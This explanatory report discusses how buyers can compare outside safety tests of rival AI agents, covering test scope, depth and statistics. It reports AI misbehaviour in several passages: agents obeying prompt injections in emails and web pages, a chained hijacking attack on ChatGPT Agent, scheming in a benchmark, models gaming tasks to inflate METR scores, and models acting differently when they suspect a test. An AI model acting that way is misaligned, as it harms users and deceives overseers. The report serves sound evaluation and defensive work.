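# Comparing the safety and security of AI agents when each vendor uses a different tester

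## What is being compared, and what a comparison can claim

An AI agent is a model together with the software, tools, permissions and safeguards that let it carry out multi-step tasks, such as editing a code base, filling in web forms or answering a company's email. In third-party testing, a body outside the company that built the agent carries out a technical examination of it. The vendor, which is the company that builds or sells the agent, usually chooses the tester and agrees with them on what to examine and how much work to put in. Rival vendors make these choices separately, and often differently. Buyers, insurers and regulators then receive the results and want to compare them.

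Suppose a hospital group is choosing between two vendors' agents to handle its appointment email. Vendor A's tester made 200 attacks on agent A, and 10 worked. Vendor B hired a different tester, which made 50 attacks on agent B, and one worked. Both reports reach favourable conclusions. Agent B may be safer, since 2% of the attacks on it worked, compared with 5% for agent A. But drawing that conclusion from these figures assumes that the two testers attacked comparable versions of the products, tried equally hard and counted the same things as a success, and that the gap is not due to luck.

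### The parts of an agent and the people who examine it

The model generates each step of a task. The harness around it includes the prompts, tools, control logic, memory and retries through which the model does its work, according to the glossary to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The tools might include a browser, a terminal or a mailbox. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use, whose data it may use them on, and when it must wait for a person's approval. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and blocking systems around the model or the product.

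All of these parts affect safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on one of three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Two rival products may therefore share a model and differ in everything else. For instance, ChatGPT Agent needed the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout, whereas Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, went ahead without asking once the user had started it. Such differences matter when a web page contains a hidden instruction to the agent that reads it, an attack known as prompt injection. If the same model follows that instruction inside two products, the one with an approval step shows its user an odd request, while the one without carries out the instruction.

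Often no single company controls all the parts. OpenAI supplies both the model and the harness of ChatGPT Agent, but HubSpot's Breeze lets business customers configure agents that run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that in such a case neither the platform nor its customer fully sees what the other contributes. Nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose among models from several providers, so a result for the vendor's default set-up may not carry over to the agent that the customer runs. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that prompt formats, settings and the surrounding environment are part of what a tester measures, and that a task may fail because of an ambiguous instruction or a broken harness rather than a weakness in the agent.

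The outside bodies also do different jobs. A tester runs technical tests, either by attacking the agent or by giving it tasks and observing what it does. An auditor checks documents, controls and evidence, and may run no tests at all. A certifier formally states that a product or an organisation meets a standard, usually based on an auditor's or tester's work. One firm can fill several of these roles. OpenAI similarly distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test or measurement, from an assessment, which is a broader judgement that may draw on test data, interviews and paperwork. Readers therefore can't tell from the words "independent assessment" on a cover page whether anybody tried to break the agent.

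### Attack success rates, pass rates and chance

The hospital's two figures are attack success rates: the share of attacks that made the agent do what it should not. Each comes from a limited number of attacks, and a second batch of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the test, would capture the underlying rate about 95 times in 100. For a share, one standard procedure is Wilson's formula:

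(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of attacks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Agent A's 10 successes in 200 attacks give an interval from 2.7% to 9.0%. Agent B's single success in 50 attacks gives an interval from 0.4% to 10.5%, which contains all of agent A's. The hospital cannot tell from these results whether attacks succeed more often against one agent than the other, even if it assumes that the two testers worked identically. A tester would need to make nearly 600 attacks on each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 5% and 2%.

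A pass rate is the share of test tasks on which the agent behaved safely by the tester's definition. It is tempting to treat it as the attack success rate subtracted from 100%, but the two measures count different things. Say that tester A spread its 200 attacks over 40 tasks, five to a task, and passed the agent on a task only if all five attacks failed. If the 10 successful attacks fell on 10 separate tasks, the agent passed 30 of 40, or 75%. If they all fell on two tasks, it passed 38 of 40, or 95%. The attack success rate is 5% either way. (Clustering of that kind also makes the interval above too narrow, because the formula treats every attack as an independent trial.)

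Neither measure shows how bad the failures were. One leaked patient file may matter more to a hospital than ten misdirected reminders. Averages can also mislead because, as El Filali and Bedar note, an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even where its average score looks strong. A confidence interval covers only the random variation from sampling attacks of the kind the tester chose. It leaves out the tester effect, the part of a result that comes from who tested and how. Tester A could run ten times as many attacks and get a much narrower interval without learning anything about what tester B's staff would have found.

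### Who tests agents now, and on whose terms

Few buyers have two reports to compare. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for three of the 30 agents in the Index: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. For 23 agents, they found no information about third-party testing. Of the 435 possible pairs of agents, only two consist of agents from different vendors that both have documented third-party testing. These are Claude with ChatGPT and Claude with Codex.

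Those figures describe public documentation. The researchers ran no tests of their own, and they marked a field as empty when they found nothing, so an agent with an empty field may still have been tested. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. A vendor may also show customers a report that it does not publish. Still, 25 of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results either, and only four had a system card, the developer's own account of a system's risks and tests, written for the agent and not just for the underlying model. When vendors do mention a test, they can give too little detail for it to be useful. HubSpot, for example, cites penetration testing of Breeze by an outside firm, PacketLabs, but gives neither the method nor the results. The count is also a year old, and political pressure for outside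 assessment has grown since.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The passages quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* set out four layers of controls and audits. First, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure they do not break into technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team is to check that this monitoring works. Third, the company is to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Fourth, an independent board committee is to receive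 the reports and see that the company fixes the problems they uncover.

The accord's wording on outside assessment leaves a great deal to each company. "Auditor or evaluator" covers both firms that read documents and firms that attack systems. "As intended" means that controls are judged against the company's own intentions, so two companies with controls of very different strength could both receive a clean assessment. The assessment covers a developer's controls over its models, so an assessor might follow the wording faithfully and never produce an attack success rate for any product. Most sellers of agents are also outside the accord. HubSpot, Perplexity and Salesforce, all in the Index, did not sign it, and their customers would learn at most that somebody had checked the controls of the company that made the underlying model.

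Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the signatories asked for independent assessment without defining who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments that differ greatly in rigour. In her example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She adds that technical evaluators know model behaviour and attacks, while assurance professionals know controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

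Desai has a commercial interest in stricter rules on who may assess, because her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain work from them. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists the same omissions in the accord. It adds several that matter more to anyone comparing results: the signatories set no testing methods or reporting requirements and took on no duty to publish what the assessors find. The accord also has no legal force and carries no penalties.

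The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends this freedom, praising an arrangement in which laboratories choose their preferred auditor and the auditor needs no government licence. It argues that this avoids the usual faults of licensing and can adapt as the technology changes. The institute also mentions possible enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, which might act against a company that breaks a public promise. These are reasons to think a company-chosen audit can be worth having, but they do little to help a reader compare two audits, because a company could keep its promise in full and still report nothing comparable to a competitor's results.

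The European Union's AI Act leaves a similar gap. Article 55 requires certain providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. El Filali and Bedar observe that the law offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain, which leaves the definition to the providers. They find this understandable because the field moves so fast that a detailed rule would soon be out of date.

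### Three claims that a test can support

Without an outside rule, a reader has to work out from each report what its tester was trying to establish. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook helps by separating three claims and matching each with a way of testing. In the table, "elicitation" means trying to draw a behaviour out of a system.

| Claim | What the tester holds fixed | What the tester should report |
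|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can complete tasks of a certain type | The type of task and a stated budget. The harness and tools may suit the particular system, as a capable user would arrange them | Harness, tools, budget, time and cost, and why the set-up is a credible stand-in for real use |
| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards hold against a certain kind of attacker | The safeguard configuration, the assumed attacker and the attacker's budget. The attack itself should be the strongest that such an attacker could credibly mount | How the attack worked, the harness behind it, the exact safeguards tested and the effort allowed |
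| Controlled comparison: one system outperforms another under a shared set-up | Tasks, scoring and budget, together with one shared harness or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance | All of the fixed conditions, the cost and the known limitations |

OpenAI sells agents and has outsiders test them, so it has a stake in how testers work. It also offers its own open-source Codex software as one candidate for a shared harness. The distinctions are useful regardless of that suggestion's merits, because they explain how two competent reports can produce results that aren't comparable. Tester A may have spent a month finding the one attack that breaks agent A, to support a claim about safeguards. Tester B may have run the same standard set of attacks it uses for every client. Tester A's higher attack success rate would then reflect a more demanding test.

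The playbook uses METR as its example of a fixed set-up. METR is a nonprofit evaluator that measures the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete at a given reliability. Within each batch of results, it uses the same collection of tasks, the same scoring method and a few reusable harnesses. When METR enlarged the collection and moved to different testing software, it announced the change and retested models so that readers would not mistake a change in the measurement for a change in the models.

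A standard harness can leave out a feature that one system needs, and so understate what that system can do. The size of this effect, and of the effect of budget, is covered under matching test depth. Similarly, a standard attack kit treats both agents alike but may miss a weakness in agent B that a determined attacker would find. Testing agents the same way can therefore make the test of each one less thorough. OpenAI concedes that tailoring a harness to every task and system would be the ideal way to get the most out of each, but is not practical at present.

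Whatever the claim, the tester also has to show that the score measures what it appears to measure. OpenAI lists several distortions to check for, including agents that exploit a flaw in the scoring, refusals that hide an ability, test answers that leaked into the training data, impossible tasks, and models that deliberately underperform when they recognise a test. These checks can change a score substantially. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disqualified successes achieved by gaming the task. A tester that skipped this review would have reported the higher estimate, more than double the corrected one, for the same model.

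In a footnote to the playbook, OpenAI leaves aside how outsiders should test for misalignment, a system's tendency to do harmful things that nobody asked for. Signatories of the White House accord promised to prevent one such harm, unintended hacking by their own models. The gap matters a good deal for agents, because the playbook gives buyers no agreed set-up for comparing what two agents might do in ordinary use, with no attacker present.

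### Ranking, thresholds and coverage

The hospital can put three different questions to its pair of reports, and they need very different amounts of agreement between the testers.

The hospital can check whether both testers examined their agents for the same risks, without using any scores. It lists the risks that matter to it, such as prompt injection through incoming email, disclosure of patient data and unauthorised changes to appointments, and marks which ones each tester covered. This works even if the testers used different methods and scales, as long as each clearly states what it examined and what it left out. The check will not show which agent is safer, but it can expose a gap that a favourable conclusion hides. For example, if tester B never sent the agent a malicious email, its 2% result has little bearing on the hospital's decision.

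Alternatively, the hospital can check each agent against the same threshold. For example, it could accept an agent only if the upper end of the 95% interval for its attack success rate is below 10%. Agent A passes because its interval ends at 9.0%. Agent B has a lower measured rate but fails because its interval ends at 10.5%, as 50 attacks are too few to rule out a rate above 10%. No test can supply the 10% threshold. In El Filali and Bedar's terms, setting it is part of risk assessment, in which an organisation decides which harms it can accept, whereas evaluation shows whether and how often failures occur.

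Comparing agents against a threshold requires their testers to have more in common than checking coverage does. Both testers must define an attack and a success the same way, and both must reach some minimum of skill and effort, or the agent with the weaker tester will pass more easily. Their effort need not be equal. If tester A works well beyond the minimum and the agent still stays under a 10% threshold, the pass is stronger evidence. Extra effort is a problem only when an agent fails, because it might have passed at the agreed minimum. OpenAI similarly says that testing with too large an attacker budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is.

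Ranking the two agents requires the most evidence. A ranking depends on the difference between two results, so an error in either result affects it, and unequal testing effort can bias it toward either agent. The chance errors in the two results also add up, which is why distinguishing 5% from 2% takes so many attacks. Even a sound ranking is temporary. El Filali and Bedar describe rankings as snapshots, valid only while the test remains hard enough to separate the systems and its contents stay out of their training data.

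The greater obstacle is the tester effect. In a simplified model, each reported rate is the sum of the rate the agent would show under an agreed standard test, the tester effect, and chance. If we ignore chance, at least three explanations fit the reports of 5% for agent A and 2% for agent B exactly. The agents may really differ by three points, with testers that are alike. Both agents may have a standard rate of 3%, with tester A's stronger attackers adding two points and tester B's weaker ones subtracting one. Or agent A may be the safer of the two, with a standard rate of 2% that its tester raised by three points, while agent B's tester lowered a standard rate of 4% by two.

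If one tester had examined both agents and been equally hard on both, its habits would not have affected the difference between their rates. With a separate tester for each agent, that difference also reflects differences between the testers, and no calculation on the two headline rates can remove this effect. More attacks by the same testers would not remove it either. The hospital needs a link between the testers: common test terms that leave them little room to differ, one tester that examines both agents, or one agent that both testers have examined.

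## Matching the scope of the tests

A test's scope is the version of the agent it covers, the tools and data the agent has during the test, and the risks tested. The hospital can check whether the scopes match by comparing its two reports on the eight items below, noting what each tester used and which agent any difference favours. If a report lacks an item, the hospital should treat it as a mismatch until the vendor or the tester supplies the missing information.

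| Item | What a mismatch does to the comparison | How it shows in a report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent version | One result may describe a product that customers cannot buy | No version number or test date, or phrases such as "early checkpoint" |
| Model and settings | A different model, or more reasoning per step, changes both what the agent can do and how often it notices an attack | A product name without a model name, different reasoning levels, or a fallback model that handled some tasks |
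| Tools and permissions | An agent cannot misuse a tool it lacks, and an approval step can stop an attack that fooled the model | No list of tools, or no word on who approved sensitive steps |
| Data reached | The same failure does more harm in one test than in the other, or goes unnoticed in one of them | Empty dummy accounts, or checks on the agent's final answer only |
| Safeguards on or off | One result describes the bare model and the other the protected product | Terms such as "railfree" or "classifiers disabled", or no mention of safeguards at all |
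| Deployment setting | A simplified environment may hide failures, or make attacks easier than they would be in real use | Terms such as "simulated" or "sandboxed", with no account of what the simulation omits |
| Risks tested | Two rates with the same name count different failures | Broad headings such as "security", without task categories or counts |
| Risks left out | A gap looks like a clean result | No list of exclusions |

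The last two rows are enough for a check of coverage, but a shared threshold or a ranking needs all eight.

A comparison can still be informative when the tests differ in scope. Suppose one tester switched off agent A's safeguards, and agent A still resisted more attacks than agent B did with its safeguards on. Safeguards normally reduce the number of successful attacks, so the mismatch puts agent A at a disadvantage, and its lead probably understates the real difference. The comparison becomes unreliable when the mismatch favours the agent that is ahead, or when nobody can tell which agent it favours.

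### How far a mismatch can move a result

Changing a model's version or safeguards can move its refusal rate on the same test from near zero to 100%. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested OpenAI's flagship model before its release on 17 November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One test asks an agent to help get around the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. With OpenAI's outer biological filters off, the first version SecureBio received refused 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent an updated version that refused every request with the same filters off. Versions with full production safeguards also refused every request, while a version with no biological safeguards refused none and scored 69.8% on the task. SecureBio could therefore have truthfully reported a refusal rate of zero or 100% for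 the same model, depending on the configuration it tested.

Settings cause subtler problems. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra ran at a reasoning setting called "xhigh" and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had stepped in. Those nine are 7% of the test, so including them could have moved Fable's score by several points. The same thing can happen in a safety test. If a vendor's filter hands risky requests to another model, the tester has to decide whether to count that model's answers. They should count for a buyer, whose staff will receive them.

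In one test of scheming, where an agent covertly works against the people overseeing it, removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) collects this result with others from across the field. It also describes AgentLeak, a benchmark of privacy leaks in groups of cooperating agents. A tester who read only the final outputs would have missed 41.7% of the violations, which occurred in internal channels such as messages between the agents. Two testers could therefore give their agents identical patient data and still report different leak rates, because one of them checked fewer channels.

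The deployment setting is harder to judge, since a simulation can be easier or harder to attack than a real network. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that the network had no cloud services, real users or security staff watching for attacks. The test therefore could not show whether the model would have gone unnoticed in a real company. However, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought the network was probably better defended than many real ones.

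Li and colleagues argue that realistic environments consistently produce higher failure rates. Their main example compares OpenAgentSafety with ToolEmu. OpenAgentSafety gives agents real tools inside isolated containers and finds unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of risky tasks. In ToolEmu, a language model imitates the tools, and the safest agent fails 23.9% of the time. This comparison is weak evidence for a general rule, because the two benchmarks used different tasks and different models, and a range across several agents is bound to look worse than the figure for the safest one. Readers can't use figures like these to adjust one tester's failure rate for an easier environment.

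Models may also behave differently when a setting looks artificial. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If tester A used a convincing copy of a hospital mailbox and tester B used an obvious mock-up, a better result for agent B might only mean that it recognised the test.

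### What 40 benchmarks reveal about the choice of risks

A buyer short of matching results may be tempted to let one kind of safety test stand in for another, on the theory that a careful agent is careful everywhere. Li and colleagues checked whether this works. They searched the research literature between January and March 2026 and found 40 benchmarks that test how agents with tools or other means of acting behave, measure safety and can be reproduced. They recorded which of ten risks each benchmark addresses, and coded its design along six axes:

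- the source of the pressure to misbehave, such as a malicious user or a booby-trapped web page
- the realism of the environment
- the tools and freedom that the agent has
- the method of scoring
- whether the benchmark judges single actions, final outcomes, patterns of behaviour or underlying tendencies
- whether it also measures useful work

The first author did the initial coding. Three language models then flagged doubtful entries for a person to recheck. The authors acknowledge that this is weaker than having a second person code everything independently.

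Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in simplified sandboxes and 26 give the agent only a fixed set of tools. 24 record only safety failures, so an agent that refused every request would get an excellent score. None focuses on robustness, meaning whether an agent stays safe when somebody rewords a request or when an early mistake carries through a long task. A test programme built from published benchmarks will have the same gaps, and the hospital should look for them under "risks left out".

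Li and colleagues then compared how 12 models ranked on four of the benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench pressures agents to meet a performance target and measures how often they break ethical or legal constraints to do so. The researchers ran the first three themselves and took the ODCV-Bench scores from its published results. One model could not complete AgentHarm, so the overall test of agreement covers 11 models.

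That test uses Kendall's W, which measures how well several rankings agree. Each benchmark ranks the 11 models from safest (1) to least safe (11), and the researcher adds up each model's four ranks. With perfect agreement, the safest model would total 4 and the least safe 44. If the rankings cancelled one another out completely, every model would total 24. The formula places the actual spread between these extremes:

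W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings (4), n is the number of models (11), and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when all the totals are equal. Tied ranks require a correction. Unrelated rankings give a W of 1/m on average (0.25 here) rather than 0, because some models will do well or badly several times by luck.

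Li and colleagues found no evidence that the four rankings agree (W = 0.10, p = 0.94). If the rankings were unrelated, a W of at least 0.10 would turn up about 94% of the time. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest violation rate on ODCV-Bench, yet every injection in AgentDojo worked on it.

The absence of evidence is weaker than proof that the rankings are unrelated. With 11 models and four benchmarks, W would have had to reach about 0.46 to pass the usual 5% test of significance, so a modest level of agreement could easily have escaped notice. InjecAgent also contributed almost nothing. Ten of the 11 models scored zero on it, and Grok 4.20 failed one case in 50. In effect the check compares three rankings. (The rounded scores in the paper give a W nearer 0.15 than 0.10, which leads to the same conclusion.)

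The AgentDojo scores also need checking. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were scored as following every injection in AgentDojo and none in InjecAgent, although both benchmarks are labelled "prompt injection". Li and colleagues believe the AgentDojo failures are genuine because models ranked similarly in its banking, Slack, travel and office work settings. However, a fault in scoring code shared by all the settings would also produce similar rankings. Transcripts of the failed cases would show which explanation is right.

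A buyer should not use one kind of result to fill in for another. If tester A reports on malicious requests and tester B on injected instructions, the hospital has only one result on each subject and cannot compare the vendors' agents on either. Even if both reports cover "prompt injection", the hospital needs to see a few example tasks from each, because one test might place a crude command in a tool's output and the other a carefully disguised one in a patient's email.

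### How the mix of tasks can reverse a ranking

Two testers can cover the same risks with the same tasks and still produce a misleading comparison if they combine the results in different proportions. Suppose both of the hospital's testers now report pass rates. Each gave its agent some malicious requests from users and some instructions injected into incoming email.

| | Malicious requests passed | Injected instructions passed | Mix of the two in the test | Overall pass rate |
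|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 40% | 25% / 75% | 50% |
| Agent B | 70% | 30% | 75% / 25% | 60% |

Agent A scores ten points higher than Agent B on both kinds of task but ten points lower overall, because its tester drew three quarters of the tasks from the harder kind, while Agent B's tester drew three quarters from the easier kind. Agent A's overall score is therefore 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50, and Agent B's is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Although neither tester made a mistake, a hospital that compared only the overall scores would buy the wrong agent.

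Reporting each scenario separately removes the problem. If the hospital also wants a single number, it can apply the same mix of requests to both agents. With half of each kind, agent A scores 60% and agent B 50%. The gap here is ten points for any mix, because if w is the share of malicious requests, agent A leads by 10w + 10(1 − w) = 10.

The choice of weights matters when each agent does better on a different kind of test. If agent B had passed 50% of the injected instructions, agent A's lead would be 10w − 10(1 − w), or 20w − 10. Agent A would lead only if malicious requests were more than half of the mix. The right value of w depends on how the hospital will use the agent, so no statistical method can supply it. An appointment agent reads email from anyone, but only staff can give it direct orders, so the hospital might put most of the weight on injected instructions. It should set the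 weights before it sees the scores, to avoid choosing ones that favour an agent it already prefers.

Reweighting needs the pass rate and the number of tasks for each scenario, which a report with only a headline score lacks. It can't supply results for a scenario that one tester skipped. It also doesn't remove the effect of chance. If each tester used 100 independent tasks, agent A faced only 25 malicious requests and agent B only 25 injected instructions. With the two scenarios weighted equally, the 95% interval for agent A's ten-point lead runs from about 4 points behind to 24 points ahead. The reweighted scores no longer put the wrong agent ahead, but the hospital would need results from more tasks to be confident that agent A is better.

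### Outside tests of two rival models

Anthropic and OpenAI released competing flagship models eight days apart in November 2026, each with a system card, which makes them a good trial of the checklist. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November for GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, Sol.

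The table below combines published accounts of the outside tests that the two cards report. Help Net Security lists the testers of the Claude model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, adds which version METR received. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the same blogger, lists the testers of Astra. SecureBio's row draws on its own report, and UK AISI's draws partly on press coverage of Zero Energy. "Open" marks details that these accounts do not settle, which a buyer would have to look for in the cards or request from the vendor.

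| Model | Outside tester | Risks | Configuration | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | METR | Open | An early version, stronger at AI research than the released model | Safeguards, settings, tools |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | UK AISI | Open | The underlying model, before release | Exact version, safeguards, tools |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Frontier Design | Open | The underlying model, before release | Exact version, safeguards, tools |
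| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Biological misuse: knowledge, multi-step tasks and refusals | Several versions, with safeguards off, partly on and fully on | Little, since SecureBio also published a technical report with methods and limitations |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Sequitur Research | Biological threats | Open | Version, safeguards, tasks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI | Cyberattack ability | In Zero Energy, a model without the public version's guardrails | Whether the tests in the card used the same set-up |
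| GPT-6.2 Astra | Irregular | Cyberattack ability | Open | Version, safeguards, tasks |

On this evidence, no cell for one model can be compared directly with a cell for the other. UK AISI looks like the best prospect because it tested both models, but the two system cards list its work under different headings. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, puts it under alignment and under monitorability (how easily an overseer can spot misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions). The November card puts it under cyber threats. A reader who went by the tester's name and assumed that UK AISI had examined Fable for the same risk as Astra could be comparing an attack on a computer network with a study of deception.

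If UK AISI did run the same cyber tests on both, the safeguards would be the next thing to match. The institute told reporters that the OpenAI models it tested lacked the protections against cyberattacks found in the public versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A fair comparison would therefore use the Claude model with its safeguards off. Testing Fable as customers receive it would partly measure an older model, Opus 4.8, because Fable blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and, as Help Net Security explains, passes those requests to Opus.

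The biology rows cover only OpenAI's model. SecureBio does plot Astra on the same chart as an Anthropic model, with both near the top of a virology test. A single tester's chart avoids many of the problems of comparing separate reports, but this one shows Claude Opus 5.5, not Fable 5.2. Astra's two sets of biology results also differ. Sequitur found large improvements over the previous model, according to thezvi, whereas SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others. The heading "biological threats" is evidently too broad for matching tests.

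METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so METR's row would probably overstate that ability in the released model. The result might still support a claim that the released model stays below some limit. It could not show which company's model is better, because the accounts of Astra's card name no outside tester for AI research.

Most of these are also tests of models. SecureBio and UK AISI did not examine the tools, permissions and filters that a vendor would add to build an appointment agent on Astra. At most, the cards can help the hospital narrow down which risks to ask the vendor about.

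### Tailored scope or a fixed core

The best argument against requiring every tester to cover the same things is what testers have found when they were free to choose what to examine. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and completes tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team had early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. The team found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, and the full chain worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, the chain would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where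 they were logged in.

No list of standard tasks would have contained that attack, because it depended on the details of one product. Agents also do different jobs. The worst outcome for the configuration of Astra that OpenAI sells for lawyers may be a leak of privileged documents, while a coding agent might do the most harm by deleting a database. Testing both on the same tasks could miss the most serious risk of each.

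Tailoring the tests makes results less comparable, and it also permits the narrow scope and favourable report that Desai warned about. This can happen without bad faith, because a vendor naturally asks for tests of the risks it has already thought about, which are the ones it is most likely to have fixed.

Li and colleagues favour more standardisation. They propose an "anchor suite" of 8 to 10 representative benchmarks that together span all the risk categories, within a framework that shares risk definitions, metrics and statistical reporting but lets testers use different environments. Their own data offer some support, since models ranked similarly across AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and office settings, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. If the AgentDojo scores are sound, a common injection test could be informative about agents in several lines of business. Because results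 differ between benchmarks, a suite that averaged injection, misuse and rule-breaking into one score would hide the differences a buyer most needs to see.

A fixed suite has weaknesses too. Vendors can tune their agents to known tasks, and the existing benchmarks it would use are mostly simplified sandboxes. Li and colleagues would need new tests to cover robustness, because no current benchmark is mainly about it. And if buyers asked only for a passing score, vendors would have little reason to pay for work like CAISI's.

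Testers can combine the two approaches, using a common core for comparison and a product-specific part for depth. For the core, every tester would take the version of the agent that customers receive, with its default settings and safeguards, and connect it to the same mock mailbox, browser and file store, filled with the same invented data. The tasks would include malicious requests, injected instructions, chances to leak data and chances to take a drastic step without permission. They would also include ordinary, harmless work, so that an agent could not do well by refusing everything. Testers would report the results and the number of tasks for each category. If an agent has no browser, they would mark the browser tasks "not applicable" rather than count them as passes. Keeping some tasks secret and replacing them regularly would make it harder for vendors to tune their agents to the test.

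For the product-specific part, the tester would start from a list of the agent's own tools, permissions and data, and work out what could go wrong with them. For the hospital, one risk might be an email that persuades the agent to cancel another patient's appointment. The tester would be free to choose its attacks, but would have to name the risks it left out. These results could show whether the agent meets the hospital's requirements for that job. They should never be averaged with the core results, because one vendor's tester may have found a much harder set of problems than the other's.

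The core should be larger when agents have more dangers in common. Two assistants that both read email and browse the web share many dangers, so a substantial core would cover much of what a buyer fears, but an email assistant and an agent that controls a warehouse robot share very few. Each broad type of agent should therefore have its own core, even though this gives up comparisons between types, which few buyers need. Certification schemes such as AIUC-1, discussed with the open market of testers, also have to separate what every agent must face from what only some need to. When money is short, a buyer choosing between similar products should spend more of it on the core, and one that has already chosen should spend it on the product-specific part.

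## Matching the depth of the tests

Two testers can look for the same risks in equivalent versions of two agents but test to different depths. Depth means the time, attempts, computing budget, skill and access that go into a test. For now, the companies that build the models largely decide it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for those companies, says its members bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The forum acknowledges that a lack of technical standards makes the assessors' results difficult to compare.

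### Why a security test gives a lower bound

A successful attack proves that an agent has a weakness, but a failed attack proves much less, because a different one might have worked. When a tester finds few failures in an agent, either the agent is strong or the search was weak, and the hospital can't tell which from the number of failures.

Some notation makes the problem exact. Let V be the success rate of the best attack that an attacker with a given budget could mount on an agent. The tester tries some of the attacks open to that attacker, and the best of them succeeds at a rate of L. The best attack the tester found can't beat the best attack available, so, leaving chance aside, L ≤ V. The tester has measured a lower bound. If g is the part that the search missed, then V = L + g, and g is never negative. The true difference between two agents is:

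V_A − V_B = (L_A − L_B) + (g_A − g_B)

The two reports include only the success rates of the best attacks each tester found, not how far those rates fall below the true ones. Suppose the best attack found on agent A works 30% of the time and the best found on agent B works 11% of the time. If tester A's figure is 5 percentage points too low and tester B's is 70 points too low, the true rates are 35% and 81%, so agent B looks much safer but is much weaker. Matching the depth of the two searches makes these gaps more alike but can't ensure they are equal, because one agent's flaws may be harder to find.

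To be sure that agent B is safer, the hospital would need an upper limit on V_B below L_A. Attacks can't establish such a limit, but an agent's design sometimes can. If agent B can't send email outside the hospital, and that restriction holds, no malicious message can make it email patient records to a stranger.

A failure that a tester finds is solid evidence, however deep the testing was. If one attack within the agreed attacker's budget works 30% of the time, the agent fails a 10% threshold, and more testing won't change that unless the vendor fixes the flaw.

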